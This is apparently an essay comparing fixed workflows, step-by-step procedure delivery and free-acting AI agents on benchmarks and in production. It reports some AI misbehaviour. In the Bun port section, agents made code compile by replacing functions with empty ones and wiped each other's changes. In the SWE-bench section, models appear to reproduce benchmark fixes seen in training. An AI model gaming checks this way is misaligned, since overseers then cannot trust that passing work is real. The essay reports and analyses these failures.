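This happened with customer service during the pilot runs, where success was 14 points lower when the model received the procedure one step at a time than when it received the whole text. Schabert and Peters used the records of failed steps to trace the gap to steps 9 and 10, which contained a decision tree for marking a case as resolved or escalated. The test for "escalated" came first, so the model matched it before considering whether the problem was already resolved. They gave the records to another agent, which put the test for "resolved" first in under a minute. The gap shrank to 4 points, and they traced the remainder to a separate problem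 with a condition in step 9.

To find this in the runs where the agent received the whole procedure at once, a reviewer would have had to read hundreds of conversations that ended in a wrong answer. When the procedure is delivered one step at a time, a reviewer who knows customer service but nothing about language models can look at the record for step 9 and object to the rule.

The agent writes the step records itself, which weakens them as evidence. Ministral still gave three ungrounded answers on know-your-business in the step condition, so a run can reach a correct answer without much of the prescribed work even when a server controls the order. An auditor should therefore check each record against the log of tool calls, which the agent doesn't write. Schabert and Peters had such logs for both conditions and calculated adherence from them. The step records also link each call to the rule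 it was meant to carry out and give the agent's stated conclusion.

### How much of the effect is built in

The design accounts for part of the fall in ungrounded answers, but the models also had to follow the procedure. They could have answered after the first step and mostly didn't.

A stricter test of adherence weakens the result. If a run must call every expected tool, delivering the procedure one step at a time lowers GLM's adherence from 87 to 84 percent and Kimi's from 89 to 83. It isn't clear that the runs that failed this test did anything wrong, because SOP-Bench doesn't list which tools each case requires. Schabert and Peters tried to infer the lists from correct runs, but whichever condition they used, the other looked worse. Ministral's ungrounded answers fell under every definition they tried, but whether they fell for the three larger models depends on the definition.

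For customer service and video classification, the lists of expected tools came from correct runs in which the model had the whole procedure at once, which could favour that condition. Leaving out both domains raises Ministral's grounded gain to 8.8 points and DeepSeek's to 5.0, and removes GLM's loss. But step-by-step delivery did the most harm in video classification, so leaving that domain out also removes the method's worst result.

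Debugging the procedures probably favoured step delivery. Schabert and Peters corrected procedures in four domains after pilot runs on the same cases later used in the evaluation. They then reran all the cases, using the corrected text in both conditions. But they fixed only the faults that showed up in the step records, and nobody checked the whole-text conversations for faults that mattered there.

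Schabert works for Amazon Web Services, Amazon produced the benchmark, and the models ran on Amazon's cloud. Still, the paper reports faults in the benchmark and losses for the proposed method. Schabert and Peters plan to release the procedures, logs and analysis code so others can repeat the work on new cases with a fixed list of required tools.

### Wide procedures and deep ones

Two other benchmarks help explain why the shape of a procedure matters so much. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) draws 397 tasks from 23 recurring jobs in the logs of Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company. In each task, the model reads a long procedure and a conversation, then gives one answer without using tools. Some procedures are wide, with at most three levels but an average of 58 end points, while others are deep, with long chains of conditions.

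The three best of 18 models, all from 2025, got about a third of the tasks right. They scored 58 to 64 out of 100 on deep procedures and 31 or 32 on wide ones. Even a wrong answer earned 20 points if it was in the right format, so the scores on wide procedures are very poor.

On wide procedures, the models chose the wrong branch, while on deep ones they skipped steps because they wrongly concluded that the conversation had already met the conditions for a later step. A server that releases one step at a time prevents this skipping, but it doesn't help the agent choose among dozens of branches.

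Wang and colleagues also describe an instruction that step delivery could make impossible to follow. The instruction gave step 9 priority over step 3 when a request involved both. Models that were given both steps often followed step 3 anyway. An agent that receives step 3 first wouldn't see the conflict.

Wang and colleagues simplified one scenario in stages to find out what confused the models. Accuracy rose sharply when they reduced the question to a single rule but left the whole procedure in place, and it rose only a little more when they removed the rest of the procedure. This fits the result with the highlighted program, where hiding text mattered less than directing attention to the right part of it. On another scenario, which required calculating a reply time, accuracy kept rising as they removed text and reached 90 percent when they asked the question alone. The surrounding text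 may do more harm when a step requires arithmetic.

*FlowBench* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) varied the form of the procedure but kept its content the same. It presented workflows for 51 scenarios as ordinary text, as Python-like code and as flowcharts in a simple diagram language. It also tested agents with tool descriptions but no workflow, which is much closer to delegating by goal than anything in the step-delivery experiment. GPT-4o completed 35.1 percent of conversations without a workflow, 41.7 percent with text, 43.2 percent with code and 42.7 percent with a flowchart. Having a workflow helped, but its form hardly affected the completion rate.

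The workflow's form mattered more when the model had to choose the next action. Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct conversation up to some point and asked what to do next. They counted a tool call as right only if its name and all required parameters matched. On a measure that penalizes both missed and unnecessary calls, GPT-4o scored 66.3 without a workflow, 69.1 with text, 69.0 with code and 75.5 with a flowchart. They suspect that a flowchart helps the model locate its current position in the workflow.

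An agent with several procedures must also decide which one applies. Xiao and colleagues tested this by giving agents the workflows for every scenario in their role at once. With flowcharts, GPT-4o's score for tool calls over whole conversations fell from 78.3 to 54.7, while its success rate fell only from 42.7 to 40.1 percent. The success rates are less reliable than the tool-call scores because GPT-4 both acted as the customer and judged whether each conversation succeeded. But these results resemble the know-your-business results in that conversations could still end well after the agent departed from the prescribed tool calls.

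## Workflows whose path is fixed in code

In a workflow, program code chooses the branch, whereas the model still makes that choice when a server releases a procedure one step at a time.

### Two tasks at Imprint

Will Larson built an internal agent at Imprint, convinced that a model with tools could handle workflows of any complexity. He still thinks this is possible, but in *Building an internal agent* he explains why he no longer thinks it's always a good idea.

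Imprint's engineers post pull requests (proposed code changes) in a Slack channel so that colleagues will review them. People often forgot to add a "merged" emoji once a change had gone in, which left finished requests looking as if they still needed a reviewer. Larson gave a model this job:

1. Fetch the last ten messages in the channel.
2. If a message contains exactly one link to a pull request, extract the link.
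3. Look up the request's status on GitHub.
4. Add the emoji if the request was merged or closed.

The agent used its tools well, but it sometimes marked requests that nobody had merged, and then nobody looked at them. Even if a model misjudged only 2 percent of messages (an invented figure), with independent errors, almost one in five passes over ten messages would contain a mistake. Colleagues couldn't tell which marks were correct, so they couldn't rely on any of them.

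Larson's team added a setting that lets a Python script coordinate a workflow in place of the model. The script has the same tools and can call a model as a subagent, but the model has control only when the script hands it over. Engineers review the script like any other code. None of the four steps above needs judgement, so a script can do all of them. New workflows at Imprint still start under a model's control, and engineers rewrite the unreliable or slow ones as scripts.

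The second task, which Larson describes in *Agents as scaffolding for recurring tasks*, did need some judgement. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, sends alerts about security vulnerabilities, and Larson wanted an agent to tell the right people about the critical ones. After he switched to GPT-5.4, the agent became good at finding the right people from ownership files and recent changes to the code. But however he worded the prompt, it also passed on some alerts rated "high" and occasionally one rated "medium". He had a coding agent rewrite the workflow, which now runs like this:

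1. An alert arrives from Dependabot.
2. A script reads its severity and whether the issue is new or resolved, and drops alerts that are low-priority or need no action.
3. The script groups the remaining issues by repository.
4. An agent with a skill about code ownership works out whom to notify.
5. A second agent turns the issues and names into a Slack message.

Larson writes that this "works 100% of the time", though he doesn't say how many alerts it has handled. The claim is believable for the severity filter, since a script compares labels the same way every time. It can't be true of the fourth step, where an agent still picks the most likely owner and may pick the wrong one.

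He had also considered keeping the original agent and adding a check that would block messages about lesser alerts. He expected that to work but found it unsatisfying. The check would have enforced the one rule that mattered and left the agent free to choose the rest of its path.

### Blueprint First

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint First, Model Second*, turned the same idea into a general framework at Alibaba. An expert's procedure becomes a program, which they call a blueprint. An engine runs the blueprint, which calls a model for limited subtasks such as interpreting an error log. When a Java server runs out of memory, for example, a line of code chooses the next step by testing whether one region of memory is more than 90 percent full.

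They tested the framework on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip. A plan must meet the traveller's explicit requests, such as a budget, and also some unstated rules of common sense, such as ending in the home city and not visiting the same restaurant twice. The blueprint keeps a list of restaurants already used and removes them from the options before the model chooses. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4:

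| Method | Plans meeting all unstated rules (%) | Plans meeting all explicit requests (%) | Plans meeting both (%) | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (an ordinary agent loop) | 16.5 | 39.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| ReAct with Reflexion (learns from failed attempts) | 13.7 | 26.7 | 9.1 | 16.1 |
| PMC (several agents) | 15.6 | 33.6 | 12.1 | not given |
| ATLAS (several agents) | 31.0 | 42.0 | 18.0 | not given |
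| Blueprint | 54.4 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 10.2 |

A workflow enforces only what its author wrote into it. The blueprint's advantage comes entirely from the unstated rules. It did slightly worse than ATLAS on explicit requests, and Qiu and colleagues explain that they had concentrated on the unstated rules.

The size of the gain is doubtful. Qiu and colleagues report an average pass rate of 35.56 percent over three runs of 1,000 test tasks, but three such runs cannot produce that average. Passing 64 of 180 tasks would give 35.56 percent, and the benchmark's validation set has 180 tasks. The blueprint's other two pass rates also fit 180 tasks, so its scores may come from different tasks than its rivals' scores. Qiu and colleagues also count only 11 violations of the unstated rules in 1,000 plans, although their own table shows that about 45 percent of plans broke at least one.

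Another objection is that whoever wrote the blueprint knew the rules and the rival agents didn't. Qiu and colleagues ran the right experiment to test this, adding every rule in the blueprint to the rivals' prompts and running 100 tasks. The blueprint scored 37.2, against 24.5 for ATLAS and 17.0 for ReAct. They define this score as the average share of constraints that a plan satisfies. By that definition, though, the main results would put the blueprint at about 71 and ReAct at about 62, so the reported scores probably measure something else. It is still very plausible that agents break rules they have been told while code follows them, but someone should repeat the measurement.

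The results were closer on two text simulations. In ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments, the blueprint solved 17 of 30 tasks and ReAct solved 13. In ALFWorld's household tasks, the blueprint solved 130 of 134, ReAct solved 122, and two methods allowed up to three attempts solved 128. The blueprint used fewer steps than ReAct in ScienceWorld but more in ALFWorld. Both approaches failed on ScienceWorld tasks about plant growth and genetics, which require discoveries that cannot be written into a fixed procedure in advance. Qiu and colleagues recommend general-purpose agents for open-ended problems like these.

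### Two diagnosis pipelines at work

Qiu and colleagues also report on two blueprints in daily use. One handles about 40 groups of memory errors a week on tens of thousands of Java servers. Engineers used to handle these errors by hand, following a runbook. The program collects the evidence and calls the model twice, once to explain the cause and once to suggest a remedy. The average time from an alert to a reviewed draft ticket fell from about 30 minutes to five, and engineers accept about 60 percent of the drafts unchanged.

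One step in this procedure, copying the server's memory, briefly freezes the server. The engine blocks this step until the server has stopped receiving customer traffic. Before the team added this guard, about six incidents a quarter involved a copy from a server in live use, and afterwards none did.

The other blueprint sorts about 800 groups of Android crashes a day. It cut the time to a draft from about four hours to eight minutes, and the share of false-positive tickets from roughly 30 percent to 8 percent. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drop in false positives to two rules. If the program can't find the crashing line in the company's code, it passes the crash to a person instead of letting the model guess which team is responsible. If no recent change looks like the cause, it doesn't file a ticket. Some of the gain may therefore come from handling fewer crashes, and the paper doesn't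 report how many are passed to people.

These are operational figures, and other things may have changed at the same time. They also support enforced checks more than fixed paths. When Qiu and colleagues removed one check, the program still followed its path, but the model invented a memory leak from empty data. An agent that chooses its own steps could have similar checks built into its tools. The tool that copies memory could reject requests to run on a live server, much as the exchange tool in τ-bench rejects an item that is out of stock.

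Writing a blueprint takes relatively little work. The two programs have 332 and 290 lines. Of 53 workflows that people wrote with the help of agents, more than 90 percent passed a basic test and a review within five rounds. Some of the others failed because the business rules contradicted each other, and the owners of the rules had to resolve the contradiction before anyone could write the program. An agent that read the same rules as prose might have followed one of the conflicting rules without telling anybody.

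### Troubleshooting guides for outages

Runbooks for outages are a good test of fixed procedures because outages vary so much. In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) caused 90 incidents in a demonstration online shop by injecting nine kinds of fault, such as an overloaded processor or a broken network connection. Their agent looks for the standard operating procedure that best matches the incident, turns it into code and runs it from start to finish. The agent then decides what to do next, guided by a prompt that recommends an order of steps but doesn't enforce it.

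The score below averages the agent's accuracy on where the fault was and what kind it was, with a small penalty for wrong guesses:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.2 | 35.5 |
| Flow-of-Action | 54.1 | 64.0 |
| Flow-of-Action without the procedures | 15.4 | not tested |

The weaker model scored nearly 39 points lower without the procedures. That is a very large effect, but both models are old, and the procedures presumably covered all nine kinds of fault.

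*StepFly* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts guides that Microsoft's engineers use into graphs of steps, and each guide's author reviews the graph. For example, an engineer following the guide for drops in a service's availability looks first for a known error, then for a recent code change that could be responsible, then for trouble in another service that the affected one depends on. Software decides when each step should start, and an agent carries out only that step, although it can see the whole guide.

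StepFly and the agents it was compared with had the same 15 guides for 80 past incidents, so the experiment shows the effect of controlling the steps, not of having a guide. With GPT-4.1, StepFly succeeded in 94.4 percent of runs, ReAct in 71.3 percent, and TaskWeaver, which uses a separate planning agent, in 80 percent. ReAct often stopped halfway or wrote faulty database queries, while TaskWeaver mostly failed by carrying out the wrong steps. A run counted as a success only if it took the correct path to the correct conclusion, which favours a system whose software controls the path.

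StepFly also extracts ready-made database queries from the guides. Without these queries it still reached 91.9 percent, so most of its lead probably came from controlling the order of the steps.

Neither study measured what happens when no guide fits. If no procedure is similar enough to the incident, Flow-of-Action has a model write a new one. Pei and colleagues describe one such procedure as imprecise but heading in the right direction, and they don't score these incidents separately. Every incident in StepFly's test had a guide. The last step of the availability guide is to call in an engineer if the earlier steps turn up nothing, and Mao and colleagues leave writing guides for new problems to future work.

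*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It compared Flow-of-Action and four other published diagnosis agents with three simple harnesses that left the investigation to the model, using 90 incidents from eight public datasets. One harness put all the evidence into a single call, another let the model write database queries, and the third was the coding agent Codex. Averaged over three mid-tier models from 2026, the simple harnesses ranked the right cause first in 65 to 77 percent of cases. The published agents did so in 16 to 53 percent, and Flow-of-Action scored highest among them.

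Bi and colleagues found that a procedure can keep an agent from reading the decisive evidence. In one incident, a shopping-cart service logged 609 refused connections to the inventory service, up from 43 before the incident. A model given this log line in a single call correctly identified the inventory service as the cause. Flow-of-Action can take only the steps in its procedures, so it would not read such a line if the matched procedure had no step for reading logs.

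This doesn't overturn the earlier result. Bi and colleagues had to rebuild Flow-of-Action from its description because its code wasn't public, and their version may be weaker than the original. A guide that engineers write for their own service also contains information a model couldn't produce on its own, such as a 51-line database query in the availability guide. But GPT-3.5 evidently needed instructions on how to investigate, and newer models often don't. A general procedure may hinder these newer models more than it helps them.

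### How often builders add checks

Alibaba's engineers surrounded their models with checks, but such checks appear to be uncommon in the 6,003 public templates examined in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026). The templates come from n8n, a platform on which people build workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. About 30 percent (1,829) had some kind of error handling, but the researchers could link it to a model's output in only 684, or 11 percent of all templates. Most of the error handling consisted of simple settings, such as trying again or carrying on after an error, and separate procedures for dealing with a failure were rare.

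Tang and colleagues also traced whether the model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending an email or changing a database, and what it had to pass through first:

| Between the model and the outside action | Workflows | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A condition, parser or other control step | 2,509 | 41.8 |
| No control step found | 1,592 | 26.5 |
| A person's approval | 167 | 2.8 |
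| The output led to no outside action | 1,363 | 22.7 |
| The researchers couldn't trace the model's output | 372 | 6.2 |

Of the 4,268 workflows that could act on the outside world, only 3.9 percent required a person's approval first. Even that figure may be too high, because a workflow with several routes to an action counted as requiring approval if just one route did. Likewise, a workflow with one controlled and one uncontrolled route counted as controlled.

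Tang and colleagues read the workflow files but didn't run them, so they could count the safeguards but not tell whether they work. The control step in the largest group might be a real check or might just sort emails into folders. Public templates are often examples or tutorials, and a company may add safeguards before it uses one.

The checks in a workflow can miss a model's mistakes. In one template, a model reads the text of a scanned invoice, and code then tidies the model's answer, checks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person. But if the model misreads $500 as $5,000 and nothing else looks odd, the error will probably get through, because no step compares the amount with the original invoice.

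In *XFlow*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter arrangement. A model's output starts as "proposed", becomes "validated" after checks on its form, and becomes "committed" only when it meets a rule written by the workflow's author, which can include a person's approval. Such a system could require someone to confirm the $5,000 before anything else happened.

### Known cases in code, the rest to an agent

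Code is reliable on cases its programmer foresaw, and a free agent can attempt the others, so the obvious hybrid checks each case first and sends familiar ones through the workflow and the rest to an agent. The water-bottle shop could refund ordinary returns through a fixed path and let an agent handle unusual requests, perhaps with a person approving any payment first.

The two can also mix more closely than in the simpler hybrid, which depends entirely on one test at the start. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for investigating outages at Meta. Each service's owners write diagnostic checks and investigation plans, and a lead agent starts from a suitable plan and changes it when the evidence points elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues argue that ordinary runbooks work when a team has anticipated the failure, but offer no new line of inquiry when the expected one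 fails. Diviner found the exact cause in 45 percent of scored cases. Meta's engineers resolved incidents about 52 percent faster with it, but that comparison wasn't a controlled trial.

Suppose, as in the invented example at the beginning, that ten of the shop's 100 requests are of kinds nobody planned for. That example assumed that the workflow recognised all ten. Suppose now that it mistakes some of them for ordinary returns and gets every one of those wrong. To keep the sums simple, say that it settles all 90 ordinary requests correctly, and that the agent settles 80 percent of what it receives and never happens to follow the workflow's sequence:

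| Unusual requests the test misses | Requests on the fixed path | Correct on the fixed path | Correct from the agent | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 8 | 98 |
| 3 | 93 | 90 | 5.6 | 95.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Path consistency goes up from 90 to 100 percent as the test gets worse, because every missed request goes through the same steps as the ordinary ones. A manager who looked only at the logs would think the system had become more predictable. But what he needs to predict is whether a request on the fixed path belongs there. If u is the share of unusual requests and m the share of those that the test misses, the proportion of fixed-path runs that don't belong there is

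u × m / (1 − u + u × m)

If 10 percent of requests are unusual and the test misses three in ten of them, then 0.03 / 0.93, or about 3 percent, of fixed-path runs are unusual requests that should have gone elsewhere. If the shop's customers change and 30 percent of requests become unusual, that share rises to 0.09 / 0.79, or 11 percent, with no change to the code.

A better agent can't make up for a test that misses unusual requests. If the test misses three of the ten unusual requests, even a perfect agent can settle only the other seven. The test can also send ordinary returns to the agent by mistake. That makes their handling less predictable, but the agent may still get them right, so a shop that wants to avoid wrong payments should probably prefer a test that sends any doubtful request to the agent.

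Some unknown cases are simple to recognise. Alibaba's crash pipeline has no handler for native crashes, so when it gets one it stops and reports that it found no handler. Other cases are harder, because a coded test can detect only the differences that its author thought of. The executor of a customer who has died, for example, can give the shop the right email address and order number, and the bottle was delivered, so her refund request passes every test in the code. The refund then goes to a card that the bank may have cancelled.

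Matching by similarity doesn't solve this. *TSGuard* (2025) reports that an earlier diagnosis system, RCACopilot, often retrieved past incidents that were worded like the current one but unrelated to it. The unfamiliar cases that most resemble familiar ones are also the easiest to miss, as Weber and Taneja found with the check that guarded their scripts.

It can also become clear only partway through a workflow that the case is the wrong kind, as happens in StepFly's availability guide when no explanations are left. If the steps so far have only read data, as all of StepFly's do, the only loss is time. A refund workflow must check for this before it issues the refund.

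Someone who handles an unusual case can then help add it to the known ones. Xie (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, notes that no runbook can list every variable in an incident, and has an agent suggest edits to the runbook after each incident. *SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for data platforms, shows which procedure an answer came from so that engineers can correct it. At Meta, a change to Diviner's stored knowledge needs a replay, quality checks and the owner's approval. The shop could similarly add a question to its executor about who is asking, and test the new branch on old requests before it goes live.

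## Software repair by fixed pipeline and by free agent

Bi and colleagues found that newer models diagnosed outages better without a published procedure, but one of the systems that did worse in their comparison was a reconstruction. The record is longer in software repair, where researchers have given the same kind of job to fixed pipelines and to free agents since 2024, while the models used in both have kept improving.

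The task comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, known as issues, from open-source Python projects. A system receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. It has no access to the tests used to check whether the patch works.

### Agentless

In 2024 most researchers tackled SWE-bench with free agents. One of these, SWE-agent, gave a model special commands for viewing and editing files, and let it decide what to do next. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether anyone needed this freedom. Their system calls a model many times but never lets it choose the next step:

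1. The model reads the issue and a tree of the project's file names, and lists the files most likely to need changes. A text-similarity search suggests others, and the program keeps the top three.
2. The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files and picks the relevant ones. It then reads their full code and marks the places to edit. The program takes four samples of these places.
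3. For each sample, the model writes ten patches, which makes 40.
4. The model also writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the bug. The program discards any that fail to do so on the original code and keeps the most common of the rest.
5. The program runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then drops those that fail the new test and submits the most common patch that remains.

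The table compares Agentless with some open-source rivals on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 issues:

| System | Model | Issues solved | Solved (%) | Cost per issue | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 | 32.0 | $0.70 | 78,166 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 92 | 30.7 | not given | not given |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80 | 26.7 | $1.14 | not given |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 74 | 24.7 | $0.14 | not given |
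| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 23.0 | $1.62 | 521,208 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 54 | 18.0 | $2.51 | 245,008 |

No open-source system solved more issues than Agentless, but eight commercial systems did, and the best of them solved 43 percent. Agentless solved only four more issues than AutoCodeRover, a difference that could easily be chance, and Moatless cost a fifth as much as Agentless. Agentless has a much larger lead over SWE-agent, but some of it may come from writing 40 patches and taking a vote, which a free agent could also do.

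The tests Agentless wrote to check its own patches were often wrong. For 213 issues, it produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug, but the human developers' fix passed only 94 of those tests. Agentless reduces the harm by ignoring a test that every patch fails.

Xia and colleagues blamed the free agents' results on the models. Agents misused their tools, struggled to choose among too many possible actions, and let one misleading result throw off every later step. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, which made it hard to find where it went wrong. OpenAI evidently saw the appeal of a simpler system, and used Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

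### A loop with one tool

By late 2025, two of Agentless's creators were working on an agent with almost no structure. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started from mini-SWE-agent, a simple loop in which the model has one tool, the command line, and no prescribed steps. They describe it as about 100 lines of code. (Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, gives about 9,000, presumably because he counts everything around the loop.)

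The evaluation company Vals AI ran dozens of models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that engineers had screened. These are some of the results in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*:

| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Solved (%) | Cost per issue | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 33.6 | $0.17 | 1.11 million |
| GPT-5 | 69.0 | $0.27 | 0.58 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | $0.77 | 1.22 million |
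| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | $1.92 | 1.61 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2 | $1.15 | 0.51 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4 | $0.10 | 0.76 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0 | $1.29 | 1.09 million |

More elaborate harnesses didn't do better. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.8 percent in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 solved 76.4 percent in Codex, compared with 82.6 percent in mini-SWE-agent. Both product harnesses cut the cost per issue by more than half. Claude Code and Codex are also free agents, so these results show the effect of the tools around the model, not of a fixed order of steps.

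### Why 97 percent can't be compared with 32

Agentless's 32 percent and Claude Opus 5's 97 percent come from different sets of issues and from models about two years apart. The benchmark has also become unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, mostly tests that required details missing from the issue description. In one case the tests import a function by a specific name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails.

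OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs of training on the benchmark. Each reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task for some issues.

These findings make the highest scores look suspicious. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 500 issues, which leaves 418 without a known flaw. Claude Opus 5 solved 485, so it must have passed at least 67 issues that OpenAI considers extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It may have seen the answers in training, or the audit may have exaggerated the difficulty. In either case, its score of 97 percent does not measure only skill at repair.

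Scores also depend on the test set-up. Xia and colleagues report 65.0 percent for GPT-5 in mini-SWE-agent, four points below Vals AI's figure for the same model and agent. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that scores rose significantly after it upgraded its scaffolding, environments and token limits in February 2026. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but scores on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark for flaws too.

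A fair comparison would run the same model in both kinds of system. LLM Stats' *SWE-bench Verified (Agentless)*, a page that collects published scores, has only one entry, Kimi K2 at 51.8 percent. The model's maker reports that it scores 65.8 percent as a free agent. The agent's 14-point lead comes from a single model from 2025, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

Leaderboards don't settle the question either. The full SWE-bench leaderboard accepts systems of any kind, so a gap between two entries can come from the model as well as the structure around it. Its like-for-like comparison runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, and *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a newer benchmark of longer coding jobs, runs every model in a free-agent harness, so neither shows how Agentless would perform with a current model.

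### Does structure hold strong models back?

The case against fixed pipelines starts from the same weaknesses that Xia and colleagues identified. A pipeline helps a weak model by making decisions for it, but it also removes useful options, such as opening another file after a patch fails. As models get better at making these decisions, they need the pipeline's help less but still lose those options.

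A rough calculation shows how the advantage could switch sides. Suppose a pipeline asks the model for three decisions and a free agent makes 30, and that any wrong decision ruins the run. Suppose also that one issue in ten needs a step that the pipeline doesn't have. If the model gets each decision right with probability q, the success rates are

pipeline = 0.9 × q³

free agent = q³⁰

| q (%) | Pipeline (%) | Free agent (%) |
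|---|---|---|
| 97 | 82 | 40 |
| 99 | 87 | 74 |
| 99.9 | 90 | 97 |

The free agent overtakes the pipeline when q passes about 99.6 percent. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so they should overtake it at a lower q. But recovery didn't help much in 2024. SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet could go back and look for another file, but in only 72.0 percent of issues did its patches cover all the files the developers had changed, barely more than Agentless's 69.7 percent.

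*Live-SWE-agent* has better evidence that freedom suits strong models. Xia and colleagues let mini-SWE-agent write its own tools while it worked, and tested this on 50 issues:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | With self-written tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 44 | 14 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 60 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 | 76 |

GPT-5-Nano failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. The gains for strong models are probably smaller than they look here, since Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved by only 4.8 points on all 500 issues. The agent also had some structure, because the harness prompted it after every step to consider whether a new tool would help. Without that reminder, Claude scored 64 percent instead of 76, so a strong model still benefited from a small fixed procedure.

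This matches Schabert and Peters' finding that delivering procedures one step at a time helped their weakest model most and reduced the number of correct answers from the stronger ones. Neither study compares a complete pipeline with a free agent across weak and strong models, which would be needed to support the argument.

Some evidence also suggests that a plain loop isn't always enough. *AgentBetta* (2026) reports a trial on eight issues, each attempted twice under a strict limit on model calls. SWE-agent solved 75 percent and a plain loop solved none, though eight issues are too few to show how large the difference is. SWE-agent is also a free agent, so the trial is stronger evidence for good tools than for fixed steps.

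Pipelines are also used to train models, and this may help produce models that later work without a pipeline. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a model that learned bug-fixing and test-writing as separate skills and solved 60.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified. The paper presents this training as a foundation for free agents. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a shortened version of Agentless, with a simpler search for the right file, so that training can focus on writing the patch.

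### Cost, repeatability and review

Even if free agents now solve more issues, people also chose pipelines because they were cheap, repeatable and easy to review.

Fixed pipelines still use fewer tokens than free agents, but they are not necessarily cheaper. The mini-SWE-agent runs in the table above used roughly 7 to 21 times as many tokens per issue as Agentless did on the 300 issues where its usage is easier to count. But prices have fallen so far that the agent solved an issue for ten cents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a seventh of what Agentless cost with GPT-4o. A pipeline using the same model might cost even less, though the saving would hardly matter to a company with fifty issues, as it would to one with a million.

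Agentless always goes through the same phases, whereas a free agent can take a different route each time, but the results of a fixed pipeline can still vary. By the same rough calculation as for the flood skill, two runs would both succeed or both fail 56 percent of the time at a success rate of 32 percent, and 94 percent of the time at a success rate of 97 percent. A strong free agent could well give steadier results than a weak model in a pipeline.

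The pipeline's clearest remaining advantage is that it is easier to review. If Agentless fails, an engineer can check whether it picked the wrong file, wrote no good patch or voted for a bad one. With a free agent, she has to read the whole log. This matters less in software repair than elsewhere, because she can read the patch, run the tests and reject the result before anyone uses it. With a refund, the shop can't tell from a correct payment whether the agent checked who was asking. The success of free agents in software repair is therefore weak evidence for letting them choose their own steps in tasks where the steps themselves matter.

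### Fifty workflows for one job

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an approach between a procedure written in advance for many tasks and an agent that works out each task for itself. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig and recurring memory errors, many of which the Rust language's compiler would catch. He translated it into Rust with about 50 workflows in Claude Code over 11 days in May 2026.

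Nobody had a procedure for this job, so Sumner first made one:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote the results up as a guide.
2. A workflow worked out when each piece of memory should be freed, and recorded the answers in a table for the other agents.
3. He tried the translation on three files. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections.
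4. He ran the same loop on all 1,448 files.
5. Further workflows fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then got basic commands running, then worked through the failing tests.

At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. When something went wrong, Sumner had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Two minutes into the full run, agents that shared one copy of the code began shelving and wiping each other's changes, so he had the commands responsible banned in the workflow. Later, when he asked for all the code to compile, agents did this by replacing the troublesome functions with empty ones. He added a rule that reviewing agents must reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

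These rules were still advisory, and some tests used so much memory or started so many processes that Sumner had the operating system enforce limits. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times anyway.

The port passed all of Bun's tests on every platform before Sumner merged it, and he checked that no tests had been skipped. Bun reports that model use before the merge cost around $165,000 and that the port had 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In July, Willison (2026) found signs that his copy of Claude Code was already running on the new version.

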